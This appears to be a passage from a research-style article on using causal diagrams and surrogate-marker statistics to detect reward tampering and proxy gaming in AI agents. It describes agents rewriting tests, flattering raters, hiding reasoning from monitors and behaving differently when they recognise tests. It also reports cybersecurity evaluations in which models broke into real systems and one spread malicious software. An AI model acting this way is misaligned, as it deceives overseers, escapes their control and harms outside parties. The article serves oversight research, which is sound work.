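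A single unusual event can also count against a diagram. Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, start from the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a diagram shows the number of tests passed as the only cause of the reward. In one run, the number of tests passed is as high as in one run out of 10, but the reward is as high as in only one run out of 10,000. If the diagram is right and the scoring worked normally, a jump this large typically has a probability of at most

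(1/10,000) / (1/10) = 1/1,000

To use the test, overseers must know where the disturbance began, or at least how many places it could have begun. They also must not have picked the run because it looked odd, since that would bias the result. This is a serious restriction, because overseers usually investigate a run for that reason.

### Diagrams that fit the same observations

A diagram can pass every test on logged data and still be wrong, because other diagrams make the same predictions. Suppose overseers record how much an agent flatters each user, the user's mood during the conversation, and the rating the user gives at the end, which is the agent's reward. Flattery and high ratings go together, but not among users in the same mood. Three diagrams predict this pattern:

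- flattery → mood → rating
- flattery ← mood → rating
- flattery ← mood ← rating

Verma and Pearl prove that, when every variable is recorded, two diagrams imply the same independences if and only if they link the same pairs of variables, whatever the direction of the arrows, and have the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. In a fourth diagram, flattery → mood ← rating, two arrows meet at mood. This diagram implies a different independence, that flattery and ratings are unrelated across all users.

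Overseers can rule out the third diagram because the user gives the rating last. Whether the agent may have an incentive to manipulate moods depends on which of the other two is right. In the first, a path runs from the agent's decision through the user's mood to the reward, so the agent may have this incentive. In the second, cheerful users attract flattery and would have given high ratings anyway. No path runs from flattery to the rating, so the path criterion rules out the incentive. More logs of the same kind would not distinguish the two diagrams, but overseers could choose at random how flattering each reply is. Moods and ratings would then change with the amount of flattery if the first diagram is right, but not if the second is.

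*Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) recommends checking how many random diagrams would pass a test before treating a pass as support for a diagram. Two of the six ways to arrange flattery, mood and rating in a chain put mood in the middle, so a third of random chains would pass this test. Passing it therefore provides little support for the diagram.

Overseers also do not have to commit to one diagram. Park and Lee describe a method for agents that know only a group of equivalent diagrams. The method finds the interventions that could be best in at least one of those diagrams. Overseers could likewise treat an incentive as possible if any diagram in the group allows it.

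Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, show that interventions divide diagrams into smaller indistinguishable groups than observations alone do. Ansanelli, Wolfe and Spekkens (2024), in *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables*, show that when experimenters can both observe and set every recorded variable, the diagrams they still cannot tell apart differ only in how they treat unrecorded variables. For example, no experiment on the recorded variables can distinguish a direct arrow from a path through an unrecorded intermediate variable. If overseers record only an agent's summary of its work and the rating it received, they cannot tell whether the summary raised the rating by informing the rater or by misleading them.

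Fairly weak experiments can separate all the other diagrams. Ansanelli and colleagues prove that experimenters only need to be able to set each variable to one value, as when researchers may ask people to stop smoking but not to start. They would have to do this for every combination of variables, of which there are 32 for the five variables in the coding agent's diagram. Even then, the data might not exclude an extra arrow, because a diagram with an added arrow can produce any data that the original can. Overseers can therefore discover that a diagram wrongly omits an arrow, but they can never fully confirm that an omission is correct.

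### Assumptions that no data can check

Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard decision process alone cannot reveal tampering, because tampering depends on what the designers assumed. Suppose two companies run identical copies of the gridworld. The first treats the setting tiles as part of its reward function and assumes the agent will leave them alone. The second runs it as a puzzle game in which switching the tiles is a legitimate way to score. Only the first company's agent is tampering, even though both agents make the same moves and receive the same rewards, and every experiment gives the same results.

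A complete physical record would not settle whether a change counts as tampering either. A camera shows whatever is in front of it, even after the agent tapes a picture of a diamond to the lens. Taping the picture there changes how the image relates to the real diamonds, but so does the agent turning its head. The designers have to decide which changes are within the intended range. Everitt and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. If the hypothesis is true, they would call this influence tampering, on the assumption that the algorithm is meant to serve useful content.

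Human feedback creates a different problem, because nobody observes the intended reward it is supposed to reflect. Suppose raters approve 80% of an agent's programs. Perhaps 80% of the programs are good and the raters are always right, or perhaps only 60% are good and the raters approve all of those and half of the bad ones. The agent then starts writing more confident summaries, and approval rises to 90%. If the raters are always right, the programs have improved. Otherwise, the share of good programs may still be 60%, with the raters now approving three-quarters of the bad ones. Overseers could randomise the summaries to confirm that they raise approval, but they still would not know why.

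The direct-learning design has the same problem. Designers can assume that users are Boltzmann-rational, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption does not hold for feedback the agent has corrupted. Overseers can measure the raters' accuracy on programs with planted bugs, but they must assume that the raters are equally accurate on other bugs, including any that the agent has tried to hide.

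Even the meaning of a missing arrow can go beyond the data. Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, distinguish several readings of increasing strength. For the missing arrow from the reward settings to the state, three of them are:

- In the logs, the settings do not help predict the next state once overseers know the current state and action.
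- In experiments, changing the settings does not change how often each next state occurs.
- In each individual case, changing the settings would leave the next state the same, whatever else would have happened in that case under other actions.

A setting that reversed the result of a fair coin toss could satisfy the second reading but would violate the third. Stronger readings let overseers answer more questions but are harder to refute, so Yang and Bareinboim recommend assuming only what a question requires.

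This advice also applies to the cross-world assumption behind one-step indirect effects. Overseers can test that assumption if they can show the checker one action and the reward function another. They do not need to assume anything about the pair of readings the same checker would give under both actions, and they could not test such an assumption without a replay.

### Channels that nobody drew

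Overseers can base a causal diagram partly on what the designers know, instead of discovering all of its structure from data, because the designers set the file permissions and wrote the scoring script. This knowledge is good evidence for the arrows they include but weaker evidence for the ones they leave out, because leaving out an arrow assumes that nothing in the system, including its bugs, connects the two variables.

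*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a connection of this kind that Anthropic discovered in July 2026. The company had been testing whether its Claude models could break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open without the knowledge of Anthropic or Irregular, the partner whose test environment it used. A diagram drawn from the intended design would have had no arrow from the models' actions to outside computers. But several models broke into real organisations' systems, and one of them, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. These incidents were not reward tampering, but designers who rule out tampering also assume that an agent's actions cannot affect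 some part of the world because the diagram has no arrow to it.

Nobody noticed the error for months. The earliest known incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic began its review only in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access, where Anthropic later found a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

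The logs already contained strong evidence against the assumed diagram. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs of its tools one at a time, and the copies classified 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly mentioned such evidence in only about 1% of its actions and usually described the outputs as part of a simulation. Anthropic also found that new monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because they accepted its description of the environment as simulated. Overseers looking for a missing arrow would therefore do better to check network records than to trust the agent's account of its surroundings.

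The prompts also never stated which systems the models were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic now asks testers to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment.

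Anthropic also found errors closer to the reward process. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which could teach models to hide it. In a diagram, this error would add an arrow that the designers had deliberately left out, running from the reasoning to the training signal. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms.

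Overseers can catch many such errors in advance. Anthropic now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second isolated environment. The escape attempt is an experiment on a missing arrow, but it covers only the routes the model finds. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software vulnerability, which a check of the settings would probably have missed. Designers' knowledge is most convincing for a small component they can test thoroughly, such as a scoring function on its own machine, and least convincing for a large system that combines parts from several companies.

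### How wrong an assumption can be

When overseers cannot test an assumption, they can use a sensitivity analysis to ask how wrong it would have to be to overturn their conclusion. Suppose that 60% of logged runs with an edited test file pass, compared with 30% of other runs, but the overseers did not record how difficult each task was. The agent may edit more on easy tasks, which would probably pass more often anyway. Some agents in *ImpossibleBench* did cheat more where the original task was easier.

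*Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) derives a limit on how much of such a ratio hidden factors can explain, however many there are. For a single factor such as an easy task, let *a* be how many times as common it is among edited runs as among the others, and let *b* be how many times as high it makes the pass rate. The factor can then produce a ratio of at most

*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1)

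If *a* and *b* are equal, both must be at least 2 + √2, or about 3.4, to explain the whole ratio of 2. This threshold is called the *E-value*. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives the general formula for an observed ratio *r* above 1:

E-value = *r* + √(*r*(*r* − 1))

A factor of exactly this strength could explain the logs. Suppose all of the edited runs and 29% of the others involve easy tasks, and the agent passes 60% of easy tasks and 17.6% of hard ones, whether or not it edits the tests. The edited runs would then pass 60% of the time and the others about 30%, even though editing has no effect.

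Overseers can judge whether 3.4 is plausible by comparing it with the strength of factors they recorded. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), which describes work at Booking.com, calls this *benchmarking*. Suppose short programs are 1.5 times as common among edited runs and pass 1.8 times as often. A hidden factor of the same strength could produce a ratio of at most 1.17, so editing would still multiply the pass rate by at least 1.7. But task difficulty may well affect the pass rate more than program length does, and overseers cannot tell from the logs by how much. *Sensitivity analysis via the proportion of unmeasured confounding* (2019) instead varies the share of cases that hidden factors affect, a share that overseers also cannot learn from the data.

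Overseers can ask the same question about an arrow they believe they have removed. Suppose they restore the original test file before scoring, but the restoration fails in a fraction *q* of runs. A repair works 70% of the time, and any program passes if a rewritten test file is still there at scoring.

| What the agent does | Expected reward | If *q* is 1% | If *q* is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
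| Rewrites the tests | *q* | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Does both | 0.7 + 0.3*q* | 0.703 | 0.94 |

The agent earns more by repairing the program than by only rewriting the tests, unless the restoration fails more than 70% of the time. But if the restoration ever fails, doing both earns slightly more than repairing alone, so the claim that the agent gains nothing by touching the tests is false. Designers who cannot guarantee that the restoration never fails can still put an upper bound on the incentive. If 1,000 trial restorations all succeed, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate *q* is below about 0.3%, which would make the gain from also rewriting the tests less than 0.001. This assumes that the restoration fails no more often when an agent is trying to make it fail.

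## Does a proxy's past record show that it will hold under optimisation?

Overseers usually trust a proxy because of its record. If programs that passed the tests have nearly always worked, rewarding a pass seems sensible. Some researchers accept this reasoning as long as the agent stays close to the behaviour that produced the record. Others object that a correlation is little help in predicting what will happen once an agent works to raise the proxy, and that designers need to know what causes what.

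Medical statisticians have faced the same problem for decades. The outcome they care about, such as survival, can take years to observe, so trials often measure a *surrogate*, a marker that responds sooner.

### The surrogate paradox

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat. Patients with these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart problems, and the drug reduced the arrhythmias, so it was approved. In later trials, it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

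In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) gave the name *surrogate paradox* to cases where a treatment improves a marker and a better marker goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with markers that met the formal criteria for surrogates at the time.

The same thing can happen to a coding agent. Suppose the proxy is whether a program passes the tests, and the goal is a program that works. Before training, the program passes and works in 40% of runs, and does neither in the rest. Training then makes the program pass in another 30% of runs, perhaps because the agent rewrites the tests, but the program still doesn't work. In 10% of runs, a program that used to pass and work now does neither, perhaps because the agent tries a shortcut that fails. The other runs don't change.

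| Share of runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passes and works | 40% | 30% |
| Passes but does not work | 0% | 30% |
| Fails and does not work | 60% | 40% |
| All passes | 40% | 60% |
| All working programs | 40% | 30% |

The pass rate rises by 20 percentage points while the share of working programs falls by 10. Passing and working are still correlated, at about 0.53, because half of the passing programs work and none of the failing ones do. Overseers who check only for a correlation will therefore still find one. They also could not have predicted the decline from the logs recorded before training, because the correlation there was perfect.

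A proxy can mislead even if raising it improves the outcome on average. Suppose designers reward the agent for running the full test suite before it submits a program. In 60 of 100 tasks, the program works whether or not the agent runs the suite. In the other 40, it works only if the agent runs the suite and fixes the bug it reveals. A randomised trial would correctly show that running the suite raises the chance of a working program by 40 percentage points.

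At first the agent runs the suite on only those 40 tasks, and every program works. Once it is rewarded for each run of the suite and has limited computing time, it switches to the 60 simple tasks, where the suite finishes quickly. The proxy rises from 40% to 60%, while the share of working programs falls from 100% to 60%. The proxy and the outcome now agree in every task, so they are perfectly correlated even though fewer programs work.

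### Conditions that exclude the paradox

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Let *S* be the proxy and *Y* the outcome, with a superscript 1 for treated cases and 0 for untreated cases.

- A better proxy goes with a better outcome: P(*Y* > *y* | *S* = *s*) increases with *s* in each group.
- The treatment does not lower the proxy: P(*S*¹ > *s*) ≥ P(*S*⁰ > *s*) for every *s*.
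- At any given level of the proxy, treated cases do at least as well as untreated ones: P(*Y*¹ > *y* | *S*¹ = *s*) ≥ P(*Y*⁰ > *y* | *S*⁰ = *s*) for every *s*.

To see why these conditions are enough, suppose the treatment raised the proxy but left its relationship with the outcome unchanged. More cases would then have a high proxy value, and high values go with good outcomes, so outcomes could not get worse. Under the last condition, any change in the relationship is for the better, so outcomes still could not get worse.

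The first two conditions hold for the coding agent whose pass rate rose from 40% to 60%. If every passing program had still worked after training, the share of programs that worked would have risen by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%. But only half of the passing programs worked, which reduced the share by 30 points and left it at 30%, lower than before training.

*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) notes that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose training had raised the proxy alone in 30% of runs and raised both in 10%, without lowering either. Then 80% of programs would pass and 50% would work. A passing program would be less likely to work than before, which would violate the last condition, but more programs would work overall.

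Logs that record both the proxy and the outcome show whether the two were correlated before training. A trial that measures only the proxy shows whether training raises it. To check whether passing the proxy still predicts the outcome as well after training, overseers have to measure the outcome in trained agents. That measurement shows them directly whether outcomes improved, so they no longer need the proxy.

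The conditions therefore save work only if overseers can carry them over from a study that measured the outcome to one that did not. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* points out that this requires the relationship between proxy and outcome to be exactly the same in both studies, which it describes as unlikely. *Efficient Testing Using Surrogate Information* (2025) calls the assumptions needed to borrow from an earlier study strong and untestable, but adds that any such borrowing requires assumptions of this kind. However, *Group Sequential Testing of a Treatment Effect Using a Surrogate Marker* (2024) says researchers can explore its assumptions to some extent with available data, and *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers criteria that involve only observed data.

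Tests of a proxy's validity apply only to the treatment that researchers studied. For an agent in training, every further round of optimisation is a new treatment. Overseers may confirm after 1,000 training steps that programs that pass their checks still work, but the agent may discover how to rewrite those checks at step 5,000.

An older criterion, proposed by the statistician Ross Prentice in 1989, requires that a test for an effect on the surrogate also be a valid test for an effect on the outcome. In practice, researchers check whether the treatment still helps predict the outcome once they know the surrogate. *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) explains why this check can fail even when the treatment works only through the surrogate. If a hidden factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome, the treated patients with good surrogate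 values include some who would have had bad values without the treatment because of that factor, and it may still harm them.

Researchers can also reason about the mechanism. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* summarises three questions that the statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging a surrogate:

- Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Training on test results might make a coding agent careless about anything the tests do not cover.
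- Might something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together? Easy tasks may produce both more passes and more working programs.
- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different cases from those where the surrogate matters? This is what went wrong when the agent ran the test suite only on simple tasks.

If the answer to each question is "probably not", researchers can be more confident in the surrogate, but *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this assessment subjective.

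Training can also break a proxy that designers meant only to monitor. Suppose overseers count how often an agent's written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, and training accidentally penalises those mentions. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. The count falls either way, so overseers who rely on it may think the agent has improved when it has only become harder to monitor.

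### Gaming, improvement and causal knowledge

The case for demanding causal knowledge goes beyond medical examples. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, study people who change their behaviour to get a better score from a decision rule, and ask when the rule leads them to improve. They define the improvement that a rule *f* produces as

*I*(*f*) = E[*Y* after people respond to *f*] − E[*Y*]

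where *Y* is the quality the designer cares about. If *I*(*f*) is positive, the rule incentivises improvement. Otherwise they say it incentivises *gaming*, a broader use of the word than Everitt and colleagues', since it would include tampering.

The paper's main example is a company that favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software. Contributing may make people better programmers, or better programmers may contribute more. Both explanations can fit the same data on past applicants, but rewarding contributions makes applicants more skilled only if the first is right.

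It might seem that designers should reward only causes of the goal. But passing a test is an effect of a working program, not a cause, and designers reward it because repairing the program is often the easiest way to pass. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical version of this point. A feature *X* raises the outcome one for one, the outcome in turn affects a measurement *Z*, and the rule rewards only *Z*. Suppose that changing *X* by *a* and *Z* by *b* costs

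½(1.25*a*² + 2*kab* + 1.25*b*²)

If *k* is −0.75, raising the two together takes less effort than raising them separately. People then raise *X* by 0.75, and the outcome rises by the same amount. If *k* is +0.75, they lower *X* by 0.75 and the outcome falls. The causal diagram, the rule and the data from before anyone responded are the same in both cases. Designers therefore need to know what an agent can easily change as well as what affects the goal.

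Miller and colleagues then prove that designing good incentives is at least as hard as working out the direction of causal arrows. Imagine a procedure that takes data on a set of variables and the cost of changing each one. If some rule would produce improvement, the procedure returns such a rule, and otherwise it reports failure. Anyone who had this procedure, and knew which variables were directly linked, could find the direction of every link as follows:

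1. Choose two linked variables, *A* and *B*, and treat *B* as the outcome to improve.
2. Let people change *A* for free, and make every other change cost more than any rule could be worth to them.
3. Run the procedure. If *A* causes *B*, some change to *A* raises *B*, and a rule can reward people for making that change, so the procedure returns a rule. If *B* causes *A*, changing *A* has no effect on *B*, so it reports failure.
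4. Repeat this for every link.

The rule in the third step uses an added copy of *A* that people will not alter, so it can take each person's original value into account. The proof also assumes that for every arrow, some change to the cause raises the effect on average. This holds in a large class of models but not in all. For instance, if *Y* equals *X* multiplied by a random number that averages zero, no setting of *X* raises the average of *Y*.

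Logs alone often don't show which way an arrow points, as with flattery and mood, so no procedure that relies only on such data can always find good incentives. Miller and colleagues stress that the task is still possible. Designers can run experiments or use what they know about the system, and they may find a good rule by luck. Overseers who can measure the outcome could estimate *I*(*f*) directly by training some agents on the rule and comparing them with agents trained without it.

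*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) shows when a proxy's past record would hold under optimisation. It assumes that designers already know which recorded features cause the outcome and which merely correlate with it. If a rule uses only correlated features, people's responses change both how common each value is and what it predicts. When the rule uses only causes, and these are independent of any unrecorded causes, responses change only how common each value is. The old relationship between the features and the outcome then still holds, as it did not for the coding agent's pass rate.

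Optimisation can itself reveal which features cause an outcome. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, imagine a university whose records show that both school grades and the make of the parents' car predict success. If the university gives weight to cars, applicants will rent expensive ones, cars will stop predicting success, and the university will give them less weight when it updates its formula. If it gives weight to grades, applicants will study more and do better at university, so grades will keep their weight. Bechavod and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, repeated retraining identifies the features that cause the outcome.

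This works only if the university observes how applicants do after each round. The model also assumes that changing one feature does not affect the others, and that the changes are real. Students who study raise both their exam score and their knowledge, whereas students who cheat raise only the score. Bechavod and colleagues exclude cheating because it would not help reveal which features matter. An agent that tampers with its test results is like the cheating student. Even when the changes are real, the university learns which features matter only after it has admitted a class of students because of their cars.

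### What causal reward models assume

Several recent methods try to build causal knowledge into a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgements to score an AI system's responses. These models often overrate responses for features such as length or flattery, and an agent trained on their scores learns to produce those features.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) summarises two 2025 proposals that require *counterfactual invariance*, meaning that a score must stay the same when only an irrelevant feature changes. One way to enforce this is to work out the score a response would receive at each value of the irrelevant feature, then average these scores, weighted by how common each value is. Designers must know which features are irrelevant and be able to measure them.

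Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, apply this averaging to models that score the steps of a mathematical argument. In one example, such a model gave 0.973 to a step that required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. Song and colleagues assume that stylistic features, such as stock phrases, influence both how an argument develops and how annotators score it. They label some steps by hand as reward hacking, then use a sparse autoencoder to find features that are more active in those steps. If a step would score 0.9 with such a feature and 0.3 without it, and they give both cases equal weight, the adjusted score is 0.6 whether or not the feature is present.

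On two sets of maths problems, the adjustment reduced hacking and improved accuracy, while intervening on random features had little effect. This supports the claim that the chosen features contributed to the hacking. But the adjustment removes the whole bias only if the list of features is complete and none of them is a sign of good reasoning. It also finds only the kinds of hacking that someone has already recognised and labelled.

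*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that is intended to work without a list of irrelevant features. It assumes that the reward model's internal representation of a response can be divided into causal factors, which determine people's preferences, and non-causal factors, such as length. The score depends only on the causal factors. A second network is trained to predict preferences from the non-causal factors, and training removes the information that makes this prediction possible.

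Yang and colleagues report more accurate scores, better-performing agents and less sensitivity to length and flattery, but their training objective does not fully explain this result. The objective moves information that predicts preferences into the causal part and out of the non-causal part. If people in the training data usually preferred longer answers, length predicts preferences and could end up in the causal part. Limiting how much information the causal part holds may discourage this, but it does not distinguish a cause from a feature that only correlates with one.

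Fokoué instead suggests using an *instrumental variable*, a source of random variation that affects people's true preference only through the quality of the response. Fokoué's example is randomly assigned response templates that constrain format but not content. But these templates change format, one of the surface features that the instrument is not supposed to affect. The calculation also requires data on true preferences, and overseers who had that data would have less need for a corrected proxy.

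Any method that looks for the causes of human approval has the further problem that flattery may well be one of those causes, because people can rate a response higher when it flatters them. A reward model that correctly identified every cause of its ratings would then reward flattery. Designers want the causes of the intended reward, but nobody records that reward, so they have to decide for themselves which causes of approval to leave out.

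### The case for correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, defend the use of a proxy's record. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal under some familiar pattern of behaviour, and that this correlation begins to break down when optimisation moves the agent away from that pattern. If designers limit how far the agent moves from it, they can rely on the correlation without knowing its cause.

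To make this precise, they start from a *reference policy*, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is *r*-correlated if, across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces, its correlation with the true reward is *r*, where *r* is above zero. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this definition, an agent that optimises a reward unrelated to the goal is not reward hacking, however badly it does, because the reward was never a reasonable proxy. An agent that improves on the reference policy, but by less than it could have, is not reward hacking either.

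In a traffic simulation, for example, the goal is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when cars drive as people usually do. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway moved freely while other cars waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true reward. Let *G* be the gain in true reward over the reference policy and *H* the gain in the proxy, each in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

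*G* ≥ (1/*r*) × (*H* − √((1 − *r*²) × *χ*²))

The *chi-squared divergence* *χ*² measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. For each combination of situation and action, we square how often the new policy produces it and divide by how often the reference policy does. The divergence is the sum of these ratios minus 1. It is zero if the two policies behave identically and grows quickly if the new policy often does something that the reference policy rarely did.

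The limit follows from splitting the proxy, under the reference policy, into a part proportional to the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. The error has a variance of 1 − *r*². A new policy can raise the proxy by reaching more cases where the error is large, but at a given distance it can gain at most the square-root term this way. Any further gain must come from the true reward.

The theorem does not cover the coding agent whose passes and working programs agreed perfectly before training, because it applies only if the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never did, and no broken program had ever passed. Suppose instead that 40% of the earlier runs produced working programs that passed, 1% produced broken programs that passed, and 59% failed, which gives a correlation of 0.98. If training still leads to the same result, *χ*² is about 8.5. The theorem then guarantees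 only that the share of working programs will fall by no more than 10.1 percentage points, and the actual fall is 10 points.

A smaller change allows a more useful guarantee. If 45% of runs now pass with a working program, 1% pass with a broken one and 54% fail, *χ*² is only about 0.01. The share of working programs must then have risen by at least 4.1 points, and the actual rise is 5 points.

To apply the theorem, Laidlaw and colleagues train agents on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √*χ*². Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but theirs usually compares how likely the trained and reference policies are to choose each action. It also measures the difference with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which penalises very unusual behaviour less heavily. Comparing actions alone can miss large changes in outcomes. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy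 that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the reference policy but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee a lower limit on the true reward.

They tested their penalty in five environments. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs, at the best penalty strength they tried.

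| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin treatment | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Chatbot responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

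In every environment, optimising the proxy alone produced a lower true reward than the reference policy did, while adding the penalty produced a higher one. The size of the improvement varied, and in the pandemic simulation the penalty recovered only about a ninth of what training on the true reward achieved. The tomato environment comes closest to tampering, because a robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant appeared watered.

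These results support the view that a record can be enough, but the experiments used more knowledge than overseers usually have. Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalty strengths by the true reward each produced. In the chatbot experiment, the "true" reward was a larger reward model. They did not train an agent on it because they had found that an agent could hack it too.

Overseers can use the lower limit even if they cannot measure the new policy's true reward. To estimate the correlation *r*, they must measure the true reward in a sample of runs from the reference policy. They can then compute the rest from the proxy and the two policies' behaviour, and a positive limit means that the true reward has risen. For a coding agent, experts could check a few hundred programs to estimate *r*. This is harder for goals that experts cannot judge reliably even in a small sample.

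A rare failure in that sample can matter as much as a common one. If broken programs passed in only one of 10,000 earlier runs, the correlation would be 0.9998, which tightens the theorem's bound. But a policy that produced such passes in 30% of runs would then be much further from the reference policy, which loosens the bound by almost as much. The theorem would still allow the share of working programs to fall by 10 percentage points.

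Overseers could easily miss the failures that separate 0.9998 from a perfect correlation. Even if 1% of runs produced a broken program that passed, a sample of 100 runs would have a 37% chance of containing none. The estimated correlation would then be 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero. Overseers would need to check about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such program at that rate, and about 30,000 if the rate were one in 10,000.

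## Do recorded and tested runs represent the agent in use?

An experiment identifies an effect under its own conditions. Suppose overseers make the test file writable in 1,000 test runs, and the coding agent edits it in 20 of them, or 2%. To conclude that the agent will also edit about 2% of the writable test files it encounters in use, overseers need to assume that the test changes only whether the agent can edit the file, and that the tested tasks resemble the tasks in use.

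In a causal diagram, let the *setting* be either a test or ordinary use. It could affect edits along three paths:

- setting → writable file → edit
- setting → cues → the agent's belief that this is a test → edit
- setting → task → edit

Overseers want to study the path through the writable file. The first assumption fails if there is also a path through the agent's belief, for example if the task reads like an exam question and the agent behaves better when it expects someone to check. The second fails if there is a path through the task, for example if testers choose short tasks and users bring long ones.

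Randomisation within the test does not correct for cues that reveal the test or for the testers' choice of tasks. If overseers lock the file in a random half of the test runs, both halves contain the same cues and the same kinds of task. The comparison correctly estimates the lock's effect on an agent that suspects a test, on tasks that testers chose.

### A tampering rate that recognition hides

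Suppose the agent recognises 800 of the 1,000 runs as tests and leaves the file alone in all of them. It makes its 20 edits in the other 200 runs, a rate of 10%. If it would have edited at that rate in all 1,000 runs had it not recognised any as tests, the true rate is 10%, five times the measured 2%.

Overseers cannot simply discard the recognised runs and report 10%, because the remaining runs may be unusual. An agent might be quickest to suspect a test when a scoring file sits in plain view, and that might also be when it is most inclined to edit. But overseers can bound the rate. Let *m* be the measured rate and *r* the share of runs the agent recognises. If recognition never causes an edit, then

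*m* ≤ rate without recognition ≤ *m* + *r*

The upper limit is the case in which the agent would have edited the file in every run it recognised.

| Share of tests recognised | Possible editing rate without recognition, if the measured rate is 2% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 2% to 7% |
| 50% | 2% to 52% |
| 80% | 2% to 82% |

A low measured rate of edits is reassuring only if the agent rarely recognizes that it is being tested. If recognizing a test never causes the agent to make edits, a high measured rate is bad news however often it recognizes tests.

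### How often models recognise tests

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, made a similar comparison at OpenAI with GPT-5.2. They collected transcripts from real ChatGPT conversations, several kinds of test, and replayed traffic, in which the model writes a new reply to a real user's earlier conversation. They used three measures of whether the model recognized tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from a test. A monitor searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of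 whether it behaves as intended). Another monitor looked for *metagaming*, or reasoning about how someone will oversee or score the work.

| | Real use | Replayed traffic | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged to be a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

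Tests of ability were just as easy to spot. The separate copies correctly classified at least 98.9% of each kind, relying mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

These measures give overseers very different bounds. If an agent never tampered in the reward-hacking tests, the upper bound on its rate without recognition would be 1.2% based on its written reasoning, but 100% based on the answers of the copies that were asked. The written reasoning may leave out a suspicion that affected the agent's behaviour. The copies had the whole transcript and a direct question, so their answers show what the model *can* recognise, which may be more than it noticed while working.

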